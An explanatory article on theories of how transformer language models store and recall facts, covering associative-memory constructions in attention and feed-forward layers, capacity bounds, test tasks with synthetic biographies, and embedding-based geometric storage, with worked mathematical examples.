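# How transformers learn, store and recall facts: theories and evidence

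## Facts, transformers and the tasks used to study recall

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a trained model will normally rank "Paris" first. The prompt doesn't contain that answer, so the model must hold it somewhere in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call it factual recall when a model produces a fact from its parameters alone. They have developed a small body of mathematical theory to explain how training stores facts in the parameters and how the model retrieves them.

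Most of this work represents a fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, call these the name, attribute and value, and other papers call the object the "answer". The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object. Theories usually assume that each subject and relation have a single correct object. For example, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, exclude relations such as "city", because France has many cities, including Paris and Toulouse.

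*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation, where a model can only reproduce the exact words in which it saw a fact such as the capital of France, from knowledge, where it can use the fact in other contexts.

### From the prompt to a prediction

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. It first cuts the prompt into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take several. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers that represents it. The prompt "The capital of France is" becomes five vectors, $x_1, \dots, x_5$. The model also receives some information about their order, which the formulas below leave out. At this point the vector for "is" contains no information about France.

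Attention changes that by moving information between positions. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, one attention head computes a weighted sum at the last position:

$$\text{head}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp\left((W_K x_i)^\top (W_Q x_T)\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left((W_K x_j)^\top (W_Q x_T)\right)}$$

The matrix $W_Q$ turns the last vector into a "query" and $W_K$ turns every vector into a "key". The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight $a_i$. The exponentials and the division, together called the softmax, make the weights positive and sum to one. $W_V$ determines what each position contributes. On the France prompt, a useful head would give large weights to "France" and "capital" and small ones to "The" and "of". The same computation runs at every position, using only that position and earlier ones. Some proofs drop the softmax and use the raw matching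 scores as weights, a simplification called linear attention.

The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, transforms each position separately. In its two-layer form it is

$$\text{FF}(x) = V^\top \sigma(W x),$$

where $W$ and $V$ each have $m$ rows and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W$ tests the input for one pattern, and the matching row of $V$ is the vector that the layer adds to its output when the test succeeds. Because the layer works on one position at a time, it can combine "France" with "capital" only after attention has brought both to the same place.

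Neither component overwrites its input. The transformer adds the output of each to the vector that went in, a step known as residual addition:

$$\tilde{x} = x_T + \sum_{h} W_O^{(h)\top}\, \text{head}_h(X), \qquad y = \tilde{x} + \text{FF}(\tilde{x})$$

The sum runs over the heads, and each matrix $W_O^{(h)}$ maps its head's output back to $d$ dimensions. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses both additions, while Nichani and colleagues leave out the one around attention. Finally, the model scores every token $z$ in the vocabulary by taking the dot product $u_z^\top y$ of the token's output vector $u_z$ with $y$, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model recalls the fact if "Paris" gets the highest score.

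Practical models stack a dozen to several dozen layers like this one and rescale the vectors along the way, whereas most of the theory covers a single layer without rescaling. With the usual proportions (heads with a combined width of $d$, and $m = 4d$), a layer has $4d^2$ attention parameters and $8d^2$ feed-forward parameters, so two thirds of its parameters are feed-forward.

### Loss and training

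Training needs a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For language models this is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(\text{correct next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and the average runs over the training data. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.1. If it spreads its probability evenly over eight capitals, the loss is $\log 8$, about 2.08. The level of the loss therefore shows roughly how far a model has narrowed down the object. Ordinary training adds up the loss at every token of a text, but Nichani and colleagues count only the token that holds the object.

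Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of text instead of the whole data set. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters follow the differential equation $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. This lets them prove that some quantities stay constant throughout training, or that some parameters grow before others. But experiments with realistic models mostly use an optimiser called AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter, and theorems about gradient flow do not automatically apply to it.

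### Embeddings and superposition

How much a network can store depends heavily on its embeddings. The simplest choice is to make them orthogonal, so that the dot product of any two is zero. A matrix can then map each token to its own output without affecting the outputs for other tokens. But a space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ orthogonal vectors, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 dimensions.

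Random embeddings get around this limit at the price of a little noise. Draw two vectors of length one at random in $d$ dimensions, and their dot product will typically be around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.02 when $d$ is 2,048. The chance that it exceeds some tolerance $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2)$. Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that a space can hold at least

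$$N \approx \exp(d\varepsilon^2/4)$$

vectors whose dot products all stay within the tolerance. For $d = 2{,}048$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ that is more than 700 million. Put the other way round, the number of dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues rely on the same kind of economy when they reserve about $6 \log N$ dimensions to encode one of $N$ possible objects.

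A single vector can also hold several embeddings at once, as their sum. Using a space this way, with more directions than dimensions and several of them added together, is usually called superposition. The dot product of an embedding with the sum is close to one if the embedding is in the sum and close to zero if it is not, plus noise that grows with the number of embeddings in the sum. With 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 again, the largest false signal from an absent token is typically about 0.5 when the sum contains 20 embeddings, so the tokens that are present can still be identified. With 500 embeddings it is about 2.3, well above the signal of one expected from a token that is present. A space can therefore have an enormous number of directions, but a vector can hold only a limited number of them at once, somewhat fewer than $d$.

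Theories differ in which embeddings they assume. Nichani and colleagues prove their storage results for fixed random embeddings, which are never trained and so carry no information about the facts. They analyze training with orthogonal embeddings that have one dimension per token, so superposition cannot arise. Ravfogel and colleagues train the embeddings.

### Two test tasks

The more abstract of the two standard tasks comes from Nichani and colleagues. They draw a subject and a relation, put them at two random positions in a sequence, and fill the other positions with noise tokens. An end marker follows, and then the object. For example, a sequence might run "door, France, seven, capital, blue", then the marker, then "Paris". To predict the object, a model must pick out the subject and relation from the noise and must have stored the object that belongs to them. The scale is small. One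 of the data sets has 32 subjects and 32 relations, which makes 1,024 facts, with eight possible objects for each relation.

In this task no two relations share an object, so a capital is never also a president. This makes the problem easier, because "Paris" is the only token that is both linked to France and a capital. But if Anna was born in Paris and works in London, both cities are linked to her and both are possible birthplaces, so those two conditions no longer identify her birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues study this harder case, removing the noise tokens and letting all relations draw on the same set of objects.

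The other task uses ordinary English. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. All of these are random except the place of work, which follows from the employer. A program then writes each sentence of a biography from one of about 50 templates, which are different wordings of the same relation. A person who "was born on October 2, 1996" in one version of her biography "came into this world" on that date in another. The researcher controls how many biographies each person gets, how much the wording varies and whether the sentences change order.

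Later studies adapted the design. Zucchet and colleagues always place the name and the relation before the object, so that every object in a biography becomes a test of recall. They also hold back some templates for each person, varying the selection from person to person. The model may have seen both the person and the template in a test sentence during training, but never together, so it cannot succeed by reproducing a training sentence. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, use 120,000 people, five relations and 100 templates for each relation. Some templates are a few words long, while others are elaborate, such as one that reveals a person's university through the tag on a golden retriever's collar.

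Researchers invent random facts mainly because nobody can be sure what a model trained on web text has read. Such a model may answer a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace because it extracted the fact from a biography, or because it saw the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that deleting the question from the training data does not help much, since paraphrases and French versions would remain. Random facts also rule out reasoning, because if a person's major is independent of everything else, the model can only have stored it. Random facts make it possible to measure storage in bits. With 100 equally likely majors, each person's major takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, and no encoding can reduce the average. Wang and colleagues stress that random facts also help studies of forgetting, because old and new facts are certain not to overlap.

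Tasks with purely random facts are somewhat less realistic, because real facts have regularities. For example, a person born in China is more likely to be called Chen. A model can exploit these regularities in real text, but we can't study how it does so using purely random facts.

### Measuring recall

In the noise-token task the object is a single token, so a prediction is simply right or wrong. Objects in biographies often take several tokens, and this calls for more than one measure. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, define three:

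- Hard first-token accuracy is the share of facts for which the model ranks the correct first token of the object above all others.
- Soft first-token accuracy is the average probability that the model gives to that correct first token.
- Exact match is the share of facts for which the model, always choosing its most probable token, produces every token of the object correctly.

First-token accuracy takes much less compute to measure, but it can overstate how much a model recalls. A birth date may begin with the month, which a random guess gets right one time in twelve, and many university names begin with "University". When Wang and colleagues trained a small model on one biography per person, it reached 95.8% hard first-token accuracy on the training texts but only 8.9% exact match. Allen-Zhu and Li, however, found the two kinds of measure similar in their own runs, so first-token results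 from different papers are not directly comparable.

Zucchet and colleagues guard against lucky guessing in another way, by computing the loss of an ideal model that predicts from how common each object is, with no information about individual people. For 100 equally likely majors, this loss would be $\log 100$, about 4.6. A model with a lower loss on held-back templates must have learned something about particular people.

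### Trained models and the three accounts

Two families of trained models recur in the evidence. One is Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, or snapshots taken during training. The training text and its order are also public, so researchers can work out what a model had read by any given checkpoint.

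Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly with public weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that, among papers from the first half of 2026 that used more than one family of language models, 62.1% used Qwen. Dunivin also notes that releases with public weights do not necessarily include the training data, and without that data it is hard to tell how often a fact appeared in training.

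Wang and colleagues run many of their tests on Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which are small and fairly close to the transformer described above. The newer Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series differ more from it, combining a form of linear attention with "mixture-of-experts" layers, in which only part of the layer runs for each token, according to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026). Findings from the older design may not hold for these newer models.

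There are three competing accounts of where a transformer stores facts. Nichani and colleagues treat the weight matrices as associative memories, which return a stored output vector when given the matching input vector. Ravfogel and colleagues locate the facts in the subject's learned embedding, which contains all of the subject's objects, so the feed-forward layer only has to select the one that matches the relation. Wang and colleagues propose that the model stores statistics about which objects appeared with each token in training, and that attention gives more weight to the tokens that narrow down the answer.

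## Facts stored as associations in the weight matrices

The oldest account treats a weight matrix as a lookup table. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for one item gives approximately the vector for another. One matrix can store many such pairs in the same weights if their vectors are different enough. Alberto Bietti, Vivien Cabannes, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee have developed this idea into a theory of factual recall in transformers. Its main attraction is that gradient descent produces such matrices almost automatically.

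### From correlation matrices to transformers

Two papers from 1972 proposed storing associations in a matrix. In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) proposed storing pairs of vectors, a key and its data, by multiplying each key by its data and adding all the products into one matrix. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) reached much the same rule by assuming that the strength of a synapse changes in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides. If the keys are orthogonal and have length one, such a matrix returns the data without error. Kohonen also saw that a matrix can store more keys than can be orthogonal to one another, with a small error, as *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) explains. That paper treated one convolutional layer of a trained image generator as a memory of this kind.

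The best-known related model is John Hopfield's 1982 network. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, describes it as a fully connected network that stores patterns in the strengths of its connections. A Hopfield network has to reproduce a whole pattern, and with a $d \times d$ matrix it can do so for only about $d/\log d$ patterns, as Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023) note in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*. The requirement on a language model is looser, which matters a great deal for capacity. The model's output vector can be quite noisy, as long as it matches the right token better than any other token in the vocabulary.

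Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to transformer weights in *Birth of a Transformer*. They trained a two-layer model on strings of characters that followed the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that the character after each of a few trigger characters changed from string to string. The model had to store the general statistics in its weights and read the exceptions from the string. Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. For each remaining matrix, they worked out which pairs it should store and measured how well it returned them during training. The trained matrices behaved much like the ones worked out by hand. This is fairly direct evidence for the account, although the pairs were made of letters rather than facts about the world.

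### One matrix as a memory

Suppose there are $N$ input tokens and each input $x$ has a correct output $f(x)$. Give every input an embedding $e_x$ and every output a vector $u_y$, all drawn at random with length one and then frozen. The memory is the matrix

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top .$$

Each term is an outer product, a $d \times d$ matrix that maps $e_x$ to $u_{f(x)}$ and any vector orthogonal to $e_x$ to zero. To recall the output for $x$, the model computes $W e_x$ and picks the output $y$ with the highest score $u_y^\top W e_x$.

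Gradient descent reaches this matrix in one step if the loss simply rewards high scores for the correct outputs:

$$L(W) = -\sum_x u_{f(x)}^\top W e_x, \qquad -\nabla L(W) = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top .$$

Starting from $W = 0$ with a learning rate of one, the first step lands exactly on the memory. Nichani and colleagues call this the correlation loss. Language models train on cross-entropy instead, for which the downhill direction is

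$$-\nabla L(W) = \sum_x p(x)\Big(u_{f(x)} - \sum_y \hat p(y \mid x)\, u_y\Big) e_x^\top,$$

where $p(x)$ is the frequency of $x$ in the data and $\hat p$ the model's current prediction. At $W = 0$ the model gives all outputs the same probability, so the subtracted term is just the average output vector. With many random outputs that average is close to zero, and the first step again builds almost the same sum, except that frequent inputs get more weight.

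Bietti and colleagues prove that the pattern continues, so that after any number of steps with frozen embeddings, the matrix is a multiple of its starting value plus a weighted sum of outer products $u_y e_x^\top$. This is perhaps the strongest argument for the account, but the form alone is weak evidence, because practically any matrix can be written as such a sum once there are more tokens than dimensions. The weights in the sum are more informative, since each step raises the weight of a pair that occurs in the data and lowers the weights of outputs to which the model assigns too much probability.

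The uneven weighting by frequency is a drawback of learning in a single step. Cabannes and colleagues study inputs whose frequency falls as a power of their rank, as word frequencies roughly do. When frequency falls with the square of the rank, the error after one large step shrinks like $d^{-1/4}$. Storing only the most frequent inputs, about $d$ of them, with equal weight gives an error that shrinks like $d^{-1}$. Halving the error takes sixteen times as many dimensions with the first method but only twice as many with the second. Training with many small steps brings the weights closer to equal, because a pair that the model already predicts well produces hardly any gradient.

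### Interference between stored pairs

Random embeddings are not quite orthogonal, so every stored pair leaks a little into the recall of every other. Writing out the score of an output $y$ for an input $x$ shows how much:

$$u_y^\top W e_x = \sum_{z} \left(u_y^\top u_{f(z)}\right)\left(e_z^\top e_x\right).$$

For the correct output, the term with $z = x$ equals one. This is the signal. Each of the other $N-1$ terms is a product of two random dot products. Both are typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so the product is around $1/d$, and it's as likely to be negative as positive. Random terms of this kind partly cancel, and their sum has a spread (standard deviation) of about

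$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{d}.$$

With $d = 128$ and 500 stored pairs, the interference has a spread of about 0.17, compared with a signal near 1. The spread rises to 0.50 with 4,096 pairs.

A wrong output receives no signal, only interference. If it belongs to another stored input, it also picks up two somewhat larger terms of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.09 here. One arises because its vector happens to resemble that of the correct output, and the other because its own input happens to resemble $x$. Nichani and colleagues work out the margin, the correct score minus one particular wrong score, for the case where each input has its own output. It has a mean of 1 and a variance of

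$$\frac{2}{d} + \frac{1}{d^2} + \frac{2(N-2)}{d^2}.$$

In the example, that makes a standard deviation of 0.28 for 500 pairs and 0.72 for 4,096.

The correct output has to beat every wrong one, so a margin of $1 \pm 0.72$ is not enough for reliable recall. If the scores are roughly normal, the highest of 499 wrong scores in the smaller memory would be about 0.65, so recall succeeds for the great majority of inputs, whereas orthogonal embeddings would allow only 128 pairs. In the larger memory, the highest of 4,095 wrong scores would be about 1.9, and recall would nearly always fail, even though the matrix has 16,384 entries, four for every pair. For the plain sum to work, the number of entries per pair therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Longer training can reduce the interference somewhat, because the cross-entropy loss keeps correcting the pairs that the matrix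 still gets wrong.

Nichani and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if every input has its own output and $d^2$ exceeds $N$ by a factor polynomial in $\log N$, then with high probability the plain sum recalls all $N$ pairs correctly. Ignoring logarithms, one matrix can hold about $d^2$ pairs, or one per parameter. A matrix of lower rank $m$, the product of a $d \times m$ and an $m \times d$ matrix, can hold about $md$. Rounding each weight to a number of bits proportional to $\log d$ leaves the recalled outputs unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on storing information in the far decimal places of the weights. In their experiments, the number of pairs that trained matrices could recall with at least 99% accuracy followed the predicted scaling, with $N \log N$ proportional to $d^2$. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives sharper asymptotics for the same kind of memory.

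A matrix can store fewer pairs when many inputs share an output. Suppose that 128 people in the example were born in Paris. When the model looks up somebody else, each of the 128 adds a term of size $1/\sqrt{d}$ to the score of "Paris", and together these terms have a spread of $\sqrt{128/128} = 1$, as large as the signal. With a fixed number of possible outputs, a matrix can therefore hold only about $d$ pairs, which is the limit that Cabannes and colleagues found. Most real relations have many more inputs than outputs, as with people and birthplaces.

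Another deliberate restriction is that the embeddings are frozen. Nichani and colleagues argue that the embeddings serve the whole network, so a single memory can't adapt them to its own task. If it could, each input's embedding could equal the vector of its correct output, and the identity matrix would recall everything. Cabannes and colleagues found that trained embeddings needed only two dimensions to map 100 inputs to five outputs without error, whereas random embeddings would need about 100. They consider it unrealistic for a transformer to match each input's embedding to its output, because different heads share the embeddings and need different outputs for the same input.

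Unlike random embeddings, trained embeddings also tend to be similar for similar tokens. *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) analyses two inputs with correlated embeddings and different outputs. If one input is much more frequent, a large gradient step that stores its association can temporarily erase the other's. With only two inputs and enough dimensions, both associations are eventually stored correctly, but when there are more inputs than dimensions, such competition can permanently erase most associations.

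### A feed-forward layer as a memory

A feed-forward layer can store pairs more flexibly, because its nonlinearity suppresses interference. In the construction behind Theorem 2 of Nichani and colleagues, the first matrix is random, so each of its $m$ rows $w_i$ tests for an arbitrary pattern. The facts go into the second matrix, whose rows are

$$v_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_x u_{f(x)}\, h_k(w_i^\top e_x).$$

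Here $h_k$ is a particular polynomial of degree $k$, the $k$-th Hermite polynomial. Every row is a mixture of all the outputs, weighted by how strongly the row's pattern responds to each input. If the layer is wide enough, these rows add up to

$$\text{FF}(e_x) \approx \sum_{z} u_{f(z)} \left(e_z^\top e_x\right)^k,$$

up to a constant factor. This is the matrix memory with one change, the power $k$. The correct term still has a dot product of one, and one to any power is one. A false match of 0.09, on the other hand, shrinks to about 0.0007 when $k = 3$. For the 4,096 pairs that overwhelmed the matrix with $d = 128$, the spread of the interference would fall from 0.50 to about 0.015.

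The layer's width limits its capacity. With a finite number of random patterns, the approximation adds an error whose variance is proportional to $N/(md)$. The layer can therefore store about $md$ pairs, again up to logarithmic factors, with $2md$ parameters. Unlike the result for matrices, this one allows many inputs to share an output. The proof assumes that $\sigma$ is a polynomial of sufficiently high degree and uses an approximation in which the weights stay close to their starting values. Practical networks satisfy neither assumption exactly.

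The experiments suggest that the result holds more widely. Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights and tried widths from one to eight times $d$. They used the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For each network size, they searched for the largest number of pairs, $N$, that the network could recall with at least 99% accuracy. $N \log N$ grew in proportion to $md$ when every input had a separate output, while $N$ grew in proportion to $md$ when there were only 32 possible outputs. The penalty for shared outputs found in a single matrix therefore doesn't appear in these networks.

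### Finding the subject and relation

A fact has two inputs, a subject and a relation, and in the noise-token task the model must first find them. The prompts in the capacity experiments were 32 tokens long, including the end marker, so 29 of the tokens were noise. Nichani and colleagues show that attention can do the filtering with another associative memory, this time in the key and query matrices. They give each head $h$ a list $\mathcal{S}_h$ of subjects or relations to look for, and set

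$$W_K^\top W_Q = \beta \sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}_h} e_z\, e_{\text{end}}^\top + \frac{\beta}{2}\, e_{\text{end}}\, e_{\text{end}}^\top ,$$

where $e_{\text{end}}$ is the embedding of the end marker and $\beta$ is a large number. The query always comes from the end marker, since it is the last token. A token on the list then has a matching score of about $\beta$, the end marker has about $\beta/2$, and everything else is near zero.

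With $\beta = 20$ and no interference, a listed token in the prompt would get more than 99.99% of the head's attention. If the prompt contains no token from the list, the end marker would get more than 99.8%. The matrices applied to the attended token map the end marker to zero, so a head adds nothing when none of its listed tokens are in the prompt. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, for example, eight heads could each cover eight tokens. On any prompt, one head would attend to the subject, another to the relation, and the other six would add nothing.

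Each list can have at most about $d$ entries, divided by logarithmic factors, because the listed embeddings share one vector in the formula above and interfere as the list grows. The model must also process the tokens it finds, which in both constructions below requires a combined head width ($H$ heads of width $d_h$) of at least about the number of subjects plus the number of relations, or $H d_h \gtrsim S + R$.

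### Storing facts in attention or in the feed-forward layer

Once the heads have found the subject and relation, either part of the transformer can hold the facts.

In the attention-only construction, the value and output matrices of each head form a matrix memory with several outputs per input. They map a subject to the sum of the vectors of all its objects, and a relation to the sum of the vectors of all objects that occur with it. In a model that stores capitals and currencies, for example, "Japan" maps to Tokyo plus yen, and "capital" maps to Tokyo plus Paris plus all the other capitals. When the transformer adds the two sums, Tokyo scores about 2, while yen and Paris score about 1 each. The model therefore outputs Tokyo without storing the triple (Japan, capital, Tokyo) as one item. In the proof, interference may shift the scores, but the correct object still gets at least 8/5 and any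 other object at most 7/5.

Besides the condition on the heads, Theorem 3 requires $d$ to be at least about as large as both $R$ and $D$, where $D$ is the largest number of objects that any relation has, because one vector has to hold all these objects. If there are at least as many relations as objects per relation, the construction needs only about $SR$ attention parameters, or one per fact. Otherwise, it needs more parameters than there are facts. For 100,000 people with six relations and 300 possible objects per relation, it would need about 30 million parameters to store 600,000 facts, even before counting constant and logarithmic factors.

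In the construction with a feed-forward layer, attention only delivers the two tokens. One group of heads copies the subject's embedding into one half of the dimensions, and another group copies the relation's embedding into the other half. The feed-forward layer receives the sum and works as a memory with the pair as its input. Its random patterns now produce a product of two powers, so that a stored fact $(s', r')$ contributes to the recall of $(s, r)$ in proportion to

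$$(e_{s'}^\top e_s)^p\,(e_{r'}^\top e_r)^k .$$

The product is large only if both the subject and the relation match, so a fact about the same subject but another relation contributes almost nothing. According to Theorem 4, this works if $md$ is at least about $SR$ and the width $m$ is at least about the largest number of facts that share one object. The embedding dimension can be much smaller than in the attention-only version.

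Both constructions come close to the best possible storage under suitable conditions, since an information-theoretic lower bound also grows with $SR$. They prove that such weights exist, but not that training will find them. For a simplified attention-only model, however, Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient flow eventually reaches zero loss.

### Capacity experiments with one-layer transformers

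Nichani and colleagues also trained complete one-layer transformers on the noise-token task. They increased $d$ while keeping the model's proportions fixed, such as the ratio of the feed-forward width to $d$. For each size, they searched for the largest set of facts on which the model reached 99% accuracy. The main experiment used equal numbers of subjects and relations, with eight objects for every relation. They trained each model for 16,384 steps on freshly generated prompts and kept the best of three learning rates.

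The number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of parameters across models of quite different shapes. The trend held with 4 and 16 heads, when each relation had as many objects as there were subjects, and when the number of subjects was the square of the number of relations. This suggests that a model can use attention and the feed-forward layer together to store facts, since otherwise the number stored should have depended on only one kind of parameter.

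A second experiment used a fixed set of 1,024 facts and varied the number of attention and feed-forward parameters separately. Models with fewer feed-forward parameters could still reach nearly perfect accuracy if they had more attention parameters, and vice versa. But below a certain number of attention parameters, adding feed-forward parameters did not compensate, as one would expect if attention must first find the subject and relation.

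These results fit the theory well, but they are weaker evidence about the mechanism, because any reasonably efficient way of storing random facts would make capacity grow with the number of parameters. Showing that a trained model adds up lists of objects, for example, would require examining its matrices. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models use similar constructions, and whether one could locate a particular fact in the attention matrices or the feed-forward layer.

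### When relations share objects

The attention-only construction works only because no two relations in the noise-token task share an object. A small example with swapped objects shows what goes wrong when they do:

| | Born in | Works in |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Paris | London |
| Ben | London | Paris |

In the attention-only construction, "Anna" becomes Paris plus London, and so does "born in". Both cities score 2, and the model has no way to choose. Different weights can't repair this as long as the model has a single head with a fixed query. For such a head, let $g(z)$ be the amount that token $z$ adds to the score of Paris minus the score of London. The query is always the end marker, so with linear attention $g(z)$ depends only on $z$ and not on the rest of the prompt. Recalling all four facts would require

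$$
\begin{aligned}
g(\text{Anna}) + g(\text{born}) &> 0, & g(\text{Ben}) + g(\text{works}) &> 0,\\
g(\text{Anna}) + g(\text{works}) &< 0, & g(\text{Ben}) + g(\text{born}) &< 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the sum of all four $g$ values is positive, but adding the two in the second line shows that it is negative. So no choice of weights works, however large the embeddings are, and the head can get at most three of the four facts right. Noise tokens don't help, because the same noise adds the same amount to all four cases. The softmax doesn't help either, because it only divides each total by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign.

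In principle, the argument can fail for several softmax heads together, because each divides by a different total, so the sum of their outputs no longer splits into a subject part and a relation part. The attention-only construction does not use this, because each of its heads puts nearly all its weight on one token. The argument could also fail if the query changes with the relation, and in ordinary sentences the last token is often part of the relation's wording.

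A feed-forward layer can solve the example. Suppose that attention delivers the sum of the subject's and the relation's embeddings, and that these are orthogonal. One unit can subtract the "works in" component of this sum from the "Anna" component and replace negative results with zero. It then gives 1 for Anna's birthplace and 0 for the other three questions. A second unit that does the same with "born in" and "Ben" gives 1 only for Ben's workplace. Both can then output Paris, and two similar units can output London. Bietti and colleagues had already pointed out the general reason, which is that a linear memory maps the sum of two embeddings to the sum of their separate outputs, so it can't give the combination its own output, whereas a nonlinear layer can.

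The proof for the feed-forward memory does not assume that relations have disjoint objects. But the layer must be wider if relations share objects, because the required width grows with the number of facts per object. With 32 subjects, 32 relations and eight separate objects for each relation, an object belongs to four facts on average. If all the relations shared the same eight objects, the average would be 128.

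## Facts stored in learned embeddings

An associative memory has to store its facts in weight matrices because its embeddings stay frozen at random values. In practice, training also changes the embeddings. Cabannes and colleagues objected that one embedding can't match all the outputs that different heads need for the same subject. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the embedding contain all of the subject's objects. The feed-forward layer then stores no facts and only selects the object that belongs to the relation.

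### Structure in memorised graphs

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, drew the contrast between associative and geometric memory. If $\Phi(u)$ is the embedding of token $u$, the simplest forms of the two score a possible next token $v$ as

$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v), \qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v).$$

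The geometric form has no matrix $W$ to hold the pairs, so the arrangement of the embeddings must itself show which tokens belong together.

In their main test, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. The model learned the edges as pairs of neighbouring nodes. For 75% of the paths, it also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the last node. They then tested it on the remaining paths. If the model stored the edges only as a lookup table, it would have to trace up to ten edges backwards in a single pass, with no training signal for the steps in between. They argue that learning this should take time exponential in the path length. Yet transformers reached accuracies as high as 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The first and last nodes of a path had developed similar embeddings, so the model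 only needed to find the first node whose embedding best matched that of the last node.

Training on the edges alone produced the same arrangement, although no training example contained both ends of a path. A lack of capacity can't explain this, since on small graphs the same set-up could learn every edge with frozen embeddings. The arrangement isn't easier to find either. In wide models on a tiny graph, an associative memory formed within two steps of gradient descent, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the arrangement in a simpler two-layer network to the leading eigenvectors of the graph, which describe its large-scale shape, but they leave open why transformers learn it.

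They also consider the associative view sufficient for unrelated facts. Ravfogel and colleagues show that learned embeddings can matter even for random facts, as long as each subject has several.

### One block for each relation

Their task has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation is a random bijection from the subjects to the same $N$ objects, so it gives every subject a different object. The prompt consists of the subject and the relation, one token each.

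According to their Theorem 4.1, a single layer can recall all $NR$ facts with an embedding dimension of $6R\log_2 N + 1$. The proof gives each object $z$ a code $v_z$ with $6\log_2 N$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. At this length, one can choose the codes so that the dot product of two different codes is at most three quarters of a code's dot product with itself. For 4,096 objects, a code has 72 entries, so the correct object scores 72 and any other scores at most 54.

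The embedding of subject $i$ has one block per relation, and the block for relation $\ell$ contains the code of the object $g_\ell(i)$. A final entry is reserved for the relation's number:

$$x_i = \big(v_{g_1(i)},\, \dots,\, v_{g_R(i)},\, 0\big), \qquad r_j = \big(0,\, \dots,\, 0,\, j\big).$$

Attention gives both tokens equal weight and doubles their average, so the feed-forward layer receives the sum, which is the full list of codes followed by $j$. The layer has to open block $j$ and close the others. It does this with a penalty $f_\ell(j) = 2|j - \ell|$, which is zero for the block asked for and at least 2 for every other block:

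$$\text{output} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{R} \Big( \big[v_{g_\ell(i)} - f_\ell(j)\big]_+ - \big[-v_{g_\ell(i)} - f_\ell(j)\big]_+ \Big).$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ replaces each negative entry with zero. Without a penalty, the two terms together give back the code. The entries of a code are only $\pm 1$, so a penalty of 2 or more makes every value inside both brackets negative, and the block becomes zero.

Suppose that Anna was born in Paris, works in London and studied in Rome, and shorten the codes to four entries. The question is where she works, so $j = 2$:

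| Block | Code in Anna's embedding | Penalty | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: born in | Paris: (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2: works in | London: (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| 3: studied in | Rome: (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The formula gives $[1-2]_+ - [-1-2]_+ = 0$ for the first entry of the Paris block and $[1]_+ - [-1]_+ = 1$ for the first entry of the London block. The output has a dot product of 4 with London's code and 0 with the other two. Ben, who was born in London and works in Paris, causes no difficulty, because a city's position in the list shows which relation it belongs to.

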